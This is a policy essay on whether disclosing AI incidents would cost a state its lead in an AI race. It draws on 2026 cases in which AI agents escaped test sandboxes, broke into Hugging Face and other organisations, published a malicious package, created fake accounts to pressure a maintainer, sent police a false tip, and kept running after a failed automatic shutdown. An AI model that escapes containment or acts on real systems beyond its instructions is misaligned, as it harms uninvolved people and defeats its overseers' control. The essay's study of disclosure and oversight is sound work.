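# Would admitting an AI incident cost a state its position in an AI race?

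## What would a government be admitting, and how could that cost it a lead?

Suppose a model in a country's national AI program breaks out of its test environment and gets into computers elsewhere. The engineers testing it shut it down and tell their ministry. Officials there must decide whether to tell their own public, a rival government, an international body, or no one else.

An AI race is a contest between states, at present mainly the United States and China, to build the most capable AI systems first. Officials in the leading country may fear that admitting the breakout will bring demands to stop work, and that the rival will carry on and catch up. Governments have other motives for silence, such as prestige and fear of attack, but the fear of losing a lead depends on predictions about what other people will do, which evidence can help us assess.

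The closest real case comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models built by others. In July 2026, AISI found that AI agents in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people who had no part in the tests. In the worst instance, AISI (2026) reported, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm. It published the incident in August and halted its riskiest cyber tests. By the start of October it was ready to resume most testing, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026). AISI had given the agents internet access to mirror an attacker's tools, so they had not broken out of anything. And because AISI does not build frontier models, it had no lead to lose. The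 case shows that a state body can report its own incident, but it is little evidence of how much reporting would set back a state that is racing.

### The terms

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system did serious harm, nearly did so, or acted outside the limits its operator had set. The US government uses a narrower term. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary guide from the federal standards institute and two security agencies, defines a "super intelligence control incident". (Super intelligence, or SI, has been the Trump administration's official term for advanced AI since September 2026.) Such an incident occurs when SI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside is harmed. Actions induced by a hostile outsider do not count. The agencies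 also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. So a government could have something serious to admit even if nobody was harmed, because its developers had lost control of a system for a while.

Disclosure means telling anyone outside the program about an incident, in confidence or in public. Notification is disclosure by one government to another or to an international body, usually in confidence. Exposure means an incident becomes known against the wishes of those who hid it.

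A pause is a halt to the training, internal use or release of advanced models. Which of these stops matters a good deal, because a developer that holds back a release can go on training and may lose sales without losing research time. Pacing, which the heads of several American AI companies endorsed in September 2026, is milder. It means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, explains the preference for pacing in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Many in the industry believe that somebody will build the technology sooner or later, so an indefinite pause looks impractical to them.

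A lead is the number of months a rival would need to reach the leader's current capability. If a state with a six-month lead makes no progress for two months while its rival keeps going, about four months remain. If the rival also slows down, which is called matching, the leader may lose none of its lead.

### Three audiences

The home public, a rival government and an international body can each press a government, but in different ways.

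Only the home public, through legislators, courts and elections, can force a pause directly. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported that AI was already an election-year issue in the United States, though much of the anger concerned the land, water and electricity that data centers use. Martin lists the July break-in by OpenAI agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face as one of three causes of a shift in public opinion that preceded the calls for a slowdown. Investors are also part of this audience, and AI stocks fell in the week of those calls.

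A rival government that receives a confidential notification has no such power. It can ask questions, leak the news, or speed up its own work. It may also learn something from the report itself, so the reporting state could lose ground without pausing any work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives two reasons why a leading state may refuse to work with a rival on safety: the rival may improve its capabilities relative to the leader's, and the work may expose sensitive information about strategic technology. The paper is about joint research, which requires far more sharing than an incident report. Still, an account of how a model escaped also gives some idea of what the model can do. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful about the incident channel, the direct line for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed in September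 2026 to set up. Sun told Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that such a mechanism does not need strategic trust first, because it starts from vulnerabilities both countries share.

An international body can demand more information, pass a warning to its members and put a government's conduct on record. The closest thing in AI today is the European Union's AI Office, which takes reports from companies. When OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, the office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). A company that wants to sell in Europe can hardly ignore the office, but a great power could more easily ignore an international body.

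A government can disclose an incident to one audience without telling the others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities but not to the public. NIST, NSA and CISA likewise treat contacting affected parties, notifying government and publishing as separate practices. Officials who picture disclosure as a press conference are thinking of the form that would most harm their state's position.

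### How the news travels, and where it stops

A foreign government will hear of an incident from its counterpart only if someone notices it, the developer tells its own government, and that government passes the news on.

Developers can be slow to notice an incident. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company detected it only in late September, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Developers also see only part of what happens. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado) gives the example of a stolen model, where the developer may see the theft but will probably not see the harm that follows on other people's machines. Some state-run influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems, so intelligence services and journalists had to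 find them.

The United States has weak requirements for developers to report AI incidents to the government. Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the beginning of 2027, New York and Illinois will usually allow 72 hours, using essentially the same definition of an incident, which no breakout so far has clearly met.

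*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to how lawmakers wrote the triggers. Most require confirmed harm. Under the California law, even the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only if it results in death, injury or property damage. A model that breaks out without doing damage, as in the opening example, could easily fall outside such a rule.

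In October 2026 the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately, and it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the process. But companies have reasons to hold back. Hoefer observes that a candid report of what failed and who knew is valuable to plaintiffs and prosecutors as well as to safety engineers. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes requiring developers to notify an agency within 24 hours, after which the agency could require all relevant developers to change their safety procedures. This would close much of the gap in reporting for models already in public use, but it would not cover models still in testing. The agency's power to order changes would also give developers another reason to be reluctant to report.

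*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) describes why states conceal the models and data they use in diplomatic, intelligence and security work, and how competition between states adds to the pressure to do so. Gomez and colleagues propose a test for when a government should tell other countries about an incident. Loss of developer control triggers escalation at once, before anyone confirms harm, much as World Health Organization rules require states to report even a single case of smallpox. But their framework keeps existing legal exemptions, which excluded a military AI targeting case they tested. The same exemptions might mean that a government never has to consider whom to tell about a breakout in a military program, where it has the most control and the most to hide.

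A government willing to tell a rival about an AI incident may find that the rival won't take the call. Thorbecke (2026) recalls in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that the Pentagon tried to reach Beijing on a crisis line during the 2023 spy-balloon crisis, and Beijing declined the call.

Other governments can also learn of an incident without the home government telling them. When an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, OpenAI itself told the Australian government, a month late, by email to a general public inbox. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports that an American firm, Frontier Security, found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had escaped a British government testing sandbox. Anyone can obtain Kimi K3 and test it, so neither Moonshot nor Beijing could have kept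 such behavior secret for long.

### Whose program is it?

The United States has a national AI program only in a loose sense, because private companies build the frontier models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites the government's relatively small investment in cutting-edge systems as a sign that no true state race was under way at the time. An American official who admitted an incident would usually be disclosing a company's incident, along with whatever it revealed about the government's oversight of that company.

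Chinese frontier models also come from companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, but the state sets more of the rules. Thorbecke cites a count of nearly 1,000 large language models in the country. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes safety frameworks issued since 2024 under the guidance of the national cyberspace regulator, and joint guidelines of May 2026 that require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by AI agents. A government that writes such rules would probably find it harder to present an incident as a private firm's affair.

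Almost all AI disclosures so far came from companies, so they are limited evidence about states. A company has to consider lawsuits, customers and its share price, and its government can give it orders, while a state has to consider how a foreign power will respond and nobody can order it to stop. Company disclosures are therefore better evidence of how the public and regulators react to bad news than of how a rival state would.

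### The five claims behind the worry

The fear that honesty will cost a state its lead is really a chain of claims:

1. Disclosure brings pressure to stop or slow the work.
2. The pressure produces a pause.
3. Rivals do not match the pause.
4. The time lost exceeds the lead, or uses up a large part of it.
5. Hiding the incident would have avoided the loss.

The worry needs all five. If a government can absorb the pressure, or rivals slow down too, or the news would have come out anyway, then silence does not buy what officials hope it will. Chains like this are weaker than they feel. Someone who gives each claim a 70 percent chance, granting the ones before it, should put the whole chain at about 17 percent. (The figures are only an illustration, and a 17 percent chance of losing something vital would still deserve attention.)

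President Trump has voiced the central part of the worry. On September 13, 2026, the day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. He answered that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, because "whoever wins AI wins", Superville and Tang reported. He said nothing about hiding incidents, but a government that thinks this way has a motive to hide them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. Officials willing to take that risk would hardly hesitate to keep quiet about a breakout. But a president so set against slowing down could probably disclose an incident and refuse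 to pause, so Trump's position supports the claim about rivals and weakens the one about pressure.

*Against racing to AGI* disputes the claim that rivals will carry on regardless. It argues that a state's decision to race changes what its opponent expects to gain from racing, and that refraining makes the opponent substantially less likely to race. The argument is theoretical, and it is more about whether to enter a race than about pausing for a few months after an accident. Martin, by contrast, sees a prisoner's dilemma among the American companies, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other will not take advantage. If firms under one government cannot easily give each other that assurance, two rival states will presumably find it even harder.

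Even if all five claims hold, the state might still be right to report. Models from American and Chinese developers have escaped test environments in similar ways, and a weakness that one laboratory finds may also be present at another that has not looked for it. For this reason, Gomez and colleagues would alert other countries even to a near-miss in which nobody was harmed. If an escaped model has entered other people's systems, the owners cannot repair the breach until they know about it. A government that stays silent keeps its lead of some months but leaves other people exposed to a danger they had no say in.

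## What followed when AI incidents became public in 2026?

AI companies admitted enough incidents in 2026 to test the first two claims in the chain: that disclosure brings pressure to stop or slow the work, and that the pressure produces a pause. Pressure came from lawmakers, employees, police and foreign governments. The companies chose to halt parts of their work for days or weeks, but by early December neither the US government nor the EU had ordered a developer to stop training because of an incident.

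The table lists the main cases in the order in which the public heard of them.

| Case | When it happened | When it became public | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | A security order, not an accident | June 12 | All customer use of both models | Less than 12 weeks |
| Break-in at Hugging Face (OpenAI) | From July 10 | July 16 (Hugging Face), July 21 (OpenAI) | Some training of models due for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
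| Break-ins during cybersecurity tests (Anthropic) | From April | July 30 | Cybersecurity tests and riskier training | Several weeks for most of the training |
| Escape to an outside chatbot (OpenAI) | September 20 | About September 25 | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | About a week |
| Visa applications and false police tip (Anthropic) | May to August | October 9 | Internet access during internal tests | Until Anthropic trusts its monitoring |

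### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test that required each to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks escaped their sandbox (an isolated test computer), swapped tips on an improvised message board and searched other companies' machines for solutions. From July 10 they worked their way into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The agents also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), which did not name them.

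OpenAI was slow to understand what its agents were doing. In late May, one team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a server outage in early July did not grasp how much this mattered. They rebuilt the server and restarted the tests. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. An OpenAI security alert went off on July 19, staff made the connection the next day, and the company told Hugging Face and the public on July 21.

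OpenAI began halting work before it disclosed anything. On July 20 it shut down the service that ran its training sandboxes, then restored it with heavy restrictions, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). This first halt was a response to the incident, and silence would not have avoided it. Hugging Face had already gone public, so OpenAI must have expected the story to come out, but even a developer that planned to tell nobody would have had to shut out the agents, which had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters on July 19.

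OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in the following weeks the company barred frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let workloads resume one by one. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

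OpenAI announced all this on August 18, after the two weeks had ended. A company that paused mainly to calm its critics would probably have announced the pause at the start. OpenAI also gave a second reason for slowing down, unrelated to the break-in. On August 7 it had found preliminary evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classes as critical. Some of the delay would therefore have happened even if the agents had never broken into Hugging Face.

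The July shutdown sharply reduced the computing power used for reinforcement learning while teams rebuilt their workflows. The August restrictions applied only to Astra. In the week after they began, computing power for Astra-class training fell by 59 percent, but the amount used for other models rose by 17 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent. They cover one week and one kind of training, and an hour of computing on a lesser model is presumably worth less in a race than an hour on the best one. Still, estimates of how much a pause would slow AI development should account for what the idle chips would be used for instead.

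The new safeguards also use computing power, and OpenAI estimates that its monitoring needs about a fifth as much as the activity it covers. That need continues after any pause ends, and a rival that skipped the monitoring would not need the extra computing power.

### The second pause

On September 20, another OpenAI research model got around the filtering meant to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot while working on a research question. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

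About five days later OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer. To outsiders the suspension looked like a reaction to bad publicity. In one case the agents had taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department site.

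OpenAI's incident report, however, links the pause to the escape of September 20. Both explanations may be partly right. The failed shutdown was already a good reason to stop on September 20, but OpenAI announced the pause only after the other stories were out. This is the year's best evidence that publicity can cause a halt, or at least hasten one.

OpenAI soon ended the halt, resuming reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, according to *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*, a brief item on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. News of the restart came on October 23, when KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* also reported that the company had cut frontier training off from the internet. A rival that relied on the news would have thought for three weeks after the restart that OpenAI was still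 paused.

OpenAI lost about three weeks of reinforcement learning on its best models during the two pauses, but the full delay was longer. The largest run was still on hold five weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure. OpenAI also decided to stop training the model that escaped in September and start a new run. In mid-November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, a version of the model it had been restricting in August.

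### Anthropic's disclosures

OpenAI's admission of July 21 led directly to one by Anthropic. Two days later, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet. It found three cases, the earliest from April, in which the models had broken into real organizations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A contractor's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake, although the models had been told they had no connection.

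In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. It continued after recognizing in its reasoning that the system was real. In another case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the package registry removed it about an hour later.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day the search began. It notified the affected organizations on July 27 and the public on July 30. As at OpenAI, the halt came before the disclosure. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, so the company could probably have kept these break-ins quiet for some time, though it would still have had to close the open connection.

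The halts went further than the July announcement suggested. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, revealed that the company had also paused training in its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks on models it had not yet released. Most of that training had resumed by then. The pause probably overlapped with Anthropic's public position in mid-August, when, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company was insisting that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Both laboratories had in fact stopped some of their training, although Axios described them as moving apart on safety.

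Anthropic had slowed down in the spring as well, before the public or its own staff knew of any break-in. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, because engineers were producing them faster than reviewers could check them. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Developers of complicated systems lose weeks to repairs whether or not they disclose an incident, so disclosure does not account for every lost week.

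By September 9, Anthropic had counted four break-ins during its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic wrote that it had agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation group, investigate them for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees who could share confidential information. This is unusually open for a company, and a government would find it much harder to offer the same access to a program it considers a matter of national security.

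The October disclosures were stranger and less serious. Anthropic had set a model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up and carry out tasks on random web pages. On July 18 the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent the Philadelphia police an invented witness account, which the company found in its logs only on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Other tests had sent 20 visa applications through a State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported that officials had processed none of them by the time Anthropic found out.

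Anthropic published these cases on October 9. The police, whose system had marked the tip as spam, called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. So even a trivial incident with no significant victim led the company to restrict its testing, but it still released its next top models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, one month later.

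Twelve weeks passed between the false tip and its publication, and for more than nine of them nobody knew there was anything to report. Most of the delay in disclosing the April break-ins also came before detection, and Anthropic admitted them within a week of finding them. Critics of late disclosure are often complaining about late detection, and a government that monitored its program poorly would face the same complaint even if it had hidden nothing.

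Other developers had similar incidents. CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) that Meta had confirmed a break-in by one of its models. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini models had entered the systems of three companies, according to The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). These confirmations are better evidence of how common the problem was than of what a company loses by admitting it, but they suggest that the first company to disclose will not look uniquely careless for long.

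The companies that halted work did not fall behind either. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second in November, behind Claude Fable 5.2. The two developers with the best-known halts of the year held the top two places. They might have been further ahead without the halts, and because both stopped some work, neither had the advantage of continuing uninterrupted while the other paused. The ranking shows only that a leading developer can lose a few weeks and stay in front.

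### The order to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government did force one halt in 2026, before any of these disclosures. On June 12 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers, which it said was the only way to be sure of complying, according to The Record's *Anthropic says US government forced it to disable cybersecurity AI models*.

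Anthropic described the order as an export control directive that cited national security authorities. By the company's account, this was a security matter, not an accident. Officials did not publish the order at the time, so outsiders could not check whether a case of misuse had prompted it. Deutsche Welle's Nik Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, described the order as an escalation in a growing showdown between the company and the Trump administration.

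Much of the disruption fell on customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries, where firms had begun to use such models to find and fix software flaws. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, advised clients to find every product that might use the two models, block or reroute it, and keep a record of any substitute. Anthropic may have lost some business to competitors.

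Three days after the order, senior technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce Department officials to discuss the government's concerns, according to China Daily's *Anthropic holds talks with US in bid to lift curbs on AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Anthropic referred to Fable 5 customers in a post on August 31, so they had the model back by then.

The order stopped the use of two models but left their developer free to train new ones. It also targeted foreigners, which makes more sense if the government was protecting an advantage over other countries than if it feared a model might escape its operators. The case is relevant to the fear of a forced pause mainly because it shows that Washington can shut off two leading models in a day. Officials therefore had the means to act against OpenAI and Anthropic after the summer's break-ins, but they did not restrict training.

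### Pressure at home

Within the industry, employees were among the first to press for a slowdown. On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to back an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Anthropic wrote that some of its senior leaders had signed. A letter with that many names was probably in preparation before July 21, so the break-in may have done more to draw attention to the letter than to prompt it.

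The Senate opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed him. TechSpot reported that Amodei's call helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Competitors that agree to slow down together risk looking like a cartel. A company responding to public alarm therefore risked losing its position if it stopped alone, or being sued if it coordinated with its rivals. Governments do not face that legal problem when they negotiate with each other.

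Voters were also unhappy, but mostly about data centers. On November 3, they voted against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count that Political Wire cited in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Such votes could slow American AI development by making it harder to build computing capacity, but even keeping every AI incident secret would not prevent them.

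President Trump refused to pause AI development in response to these events. He had said in mid-September that the United States should stay ahead of China. After the federal website incidents became public and OpenAI stopped training for the second time, he told reporters that the country was not going to be "putting on brakes". He said people wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". Condon added that Trump thought fears about AI were overblown and suggested that he planned no crackdown.

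In the same week, Trump had met China's president, Xi Jinping, and agreed to share information about AI dangers. Stan (2026) noted in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that by October the White House required companies to disclose incidents. The administration would hardly have asked for more disclosures if it had expected each one to end the US lead. It evidently thought it could receive bad news, and even pass some of it to Beijing, without slowing down.

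The American evidence therefore supports the first claim in the chain much better than the second. Pressure came from several sides, including the heads of the companies that would have had to slow down, but it produced no national pause. One reason was the country's lead in the race. The more a government values its position, the more willing it will be to resist demands to stop. This should reassure officials who fear that admitting an incident would force them to pause, though it is less reassuring for anyone who thinks a pause would be wise.

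Other governments might not be able to hold out as easily. Trump opposed new restrictions from the start, and his party did not need the votes of people who wanted a pause to keep him in office. A prime minister who depends on a coalition partner might have less room to refuse. Even in the United States, a president who took the warnings more seriously could have used the same incidents to justify a halt, but that would not have been a loss for the government because it would have chosen the halt itself.

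### Pressure from abroad

The European Union has more formal power over the companies than any other foreign authority. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The powers took effect two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, so the break-ins immediately became a test of how the Commission would use them.

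The European Commission has moved slowly. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month. By then, more than four months had passed since the first disclosure, and both companies had released new flagship models.

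The Commission may also lack authority over these incidents. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers tests inside a laboratory. If they are right, the Commission could regulate a model once it is on sale but could not punish its developer for what the model did during testing. The argument seems stronger for OpenAI's research model, which the company never meant to sell, than for Claude Haiku 4.5, which businesses could already buy when it wrote to the Philadelphia police during a test. Companies will be warier of reporting breakouts during testing if a report can lead to a fine of 3 percent of their turnover.

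Even a severe European decision would not cause the kind of pause that worries a state in an AI race. A company that lost the European market would lose revenue, and perhaps some of the money for its next model, but its researchers in California could keep training models.

Australia's experience shows how little a smaller country can do. In June, an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, and reached files that were not public, but the authorities heard of it only in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized the company's response, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) described emails and texts that revealed the government's own delays. OpenAI stopped training a few days after the news broke, but it gave the September 20 escape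 as the reason.

Wallstreetcn reported that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents. Each organization could complain, sue or talk to the press. The total pressure is large, but it comes in small amounts from separate organizations and mostly concerns repairs and compensation. None of it amounts to a demand that a country stop developing AI.

### From companies to states

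The engineering reason for a halt carries over best from companies to governments. If a model can get out of its sandbox, the company or ministry running it has to stop it and fix the sandbox. A state could avoid that delay by leaving the flaw in place, and secrecy would make this easier because nobody outside would know about it. But the time saved would come from skipping the repair, and the state would run the same risk again with a more capable model.

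The companies' experience is a weaker guide to the political effects of a pause on a state. Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public and had to persuade investors, customers and regulators that they were in control. A short, well-explained pause can help a company do that. It might help a government less, because a rival could see the pause as a sign of weakness or as an opportunity.

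The incidents that became public may also be a biased sample. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that agents took over a wiki page to exchange messages, and that OpenAI kept quiet about it while dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in. That incident eventually came out, but others may not have, and those still hidden could be the ones their developers expected to be most damaging to disclose. If so, the public cases make disclosure look less damaging than it is. Hugging Face is a partial exception, because the victim spoke first and OpenAI could not choose whether the break-in became public.

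The harm in these cases was also small. It consisted of stolen credentials, some private data, several days of unauthorized access at Hugging Face and a murder tip in a spam folder. A president can dismiss that more easily than a blackout or a death, and an incident as severe as either of those might lead to a pause, though the incidents in the summer of 2026 did not.

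## What did admitting an accident cost states in earlier cases?

Older programs are harsher tests than the AI incidents of 2026. A fire killed three American astronauts during the Moon race. An American hydrogen bomb contaminated inhabited islands and a foreign fishing boat. US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and avian flu, and South Africa announced a new coronavirus variant.

All four cases became public, so they are a poor guide to what losses secrecy might have prevented. The Soviet nuclear accidents at Kyshtym and Chernobyl are better evidence of that. Only the Moon race and the nuclear arms race put a state's position against a rival at stake. The other two cases are still useful because the laboratory accidents led to a long pause and Omicron led to swift punishment from abroad.

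### The Apollo fire and the Soviet crash

On January 27, 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a countdown rehearsal at Cape Kennedy, less than four weeks before their planned launch. NASA set up a review board the next day. The board published a 3,000-page report on April 9, and both houses of Congress held hearings in April and May, according to NASA's *55 Years Ago*. Investigators never found the exact source of ignition, but they found that the cabin held pressurized pure oxygen and too much flammable material, and that the hatch took 90 seconds to open under ideal conditions.

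After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA's administrator, James Webb, said that everyone had expected such an accident sooner or later, but "it's not going to be permitted to stop the program". The program continued, though astronauts did not fly again until Apollo 7 in October 1968, about 20 months after the fire.

That figure overstates the time NASA lost. The Saturn V Moon rocket first flew in November 1967 and the lunar module in January 1968, both without crews. A landing needed both, so NASA could not have landed on the Moon in 1967 even without the fire. The agency also moved its crews to a newer version of the spacecraft, which, unlike the older one, could dock with the lunar module. Engineers had already planned to add the quick-opening hatch and now had time to install it, according to Smithsonian Magazine (2018). Some of the delay was still real. In May 1967 NASA hoped to fly a crew as early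 as the following spring, and it missed that date by several months.

The Soviet Union had not flown a cosmonaut for two years when the Apollo 1 fire broke out. It launched Soyuz 1 on April 23, 1967, with Vladimir Komarov aboard, hoping to regain the initiative while the Americans were still recovering from the fire, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The spacecraft was not ready. The Space Review puts part of the blame on political pressure to fly in time for several anniversaries that year and to reassert Soviet dominance in space. The parachute failed, Komarov died, and the Soviet Union flew no cosmonauts for 18 months. Soyuz 3 launched in October 1968, four days after Apollo 7 landed, according to NASA's *50 Years Ago, Soviets Return Cosmonauts to Space*.

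The Soviet accident makes the comparison with AI much weaker. The United States stood still alone for less than three months, and after that both countries were repairing their spacecraft. Nobody can tell from this case what a rival that had no accident would have done with 20 months, and no government can count on its rival having an accident too.

Soyuz 1 probably mattered less for the Moon landing itself, though. The Soviet Moon rocket, the N-1, did not fly until February 1969, more than a year after the Saturn V, and all four of its launches failed. Even if Soyuz 1 had gone perfectly, the Soviet Union would have struggled to land anyone before the United States did in July 1969. But it might have been the first to send a crew around the Moon, a trip its uncrewed Zond 5 made in September 1968. NASA suggests that Zond 5, Soyuz 3 and satellite pictures of the N-1 on its launch pad may have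 added to the pressure to send Apollo 8 to the Moon, which the agency did that December.

The Americans kept their position mainly because their lead was longer than the halt, at least in the one piece of hardware that decided the race.

The two recoveries also allow a rough comparison of openness and secrecy. Drew Ex Machina's *Soyuz 3* (2018) describes Apollo as recovering under the eye of the American public and Soyuz as recovering behind the scenes. Moscow announced Komarov's death within a day but hid much of the rest, and it did not admit until the 1980s that Soyuz 3 had failed at a planned docking. The two programs still took similar times to fly a crew again, 18 months for Soyuz and 20 for Apollo. Each had to redesign a spacecraft and test it without people aboard. If hearings and press coverage slowed NASA down, the delay was too small to detect from those dates.

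### The gain-of-function pause

In 2014 the US government stopped funding gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous or more contagious, after safety breaches at federal laboratories that handled anthrax and avian flu (Steenhuysen, 2017, *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs*). According to the journalist Talha Burki, none of that year's widely publicized accidents involved gain-of-function experiments.

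NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, a notice from the main federal funder of medical research, explained that the accidents had led the government to reassess the field's risks and benefits. Scientists had been arguing about the field since at least 2012, when two papers on avian flu intensified the dispute, and the accidents gave critics an opportunity to press their case. An official in an AI program could reasonably fear that a breakout during a cybersecurity test might similarly halt the training of quite different models, if those models already worried people.

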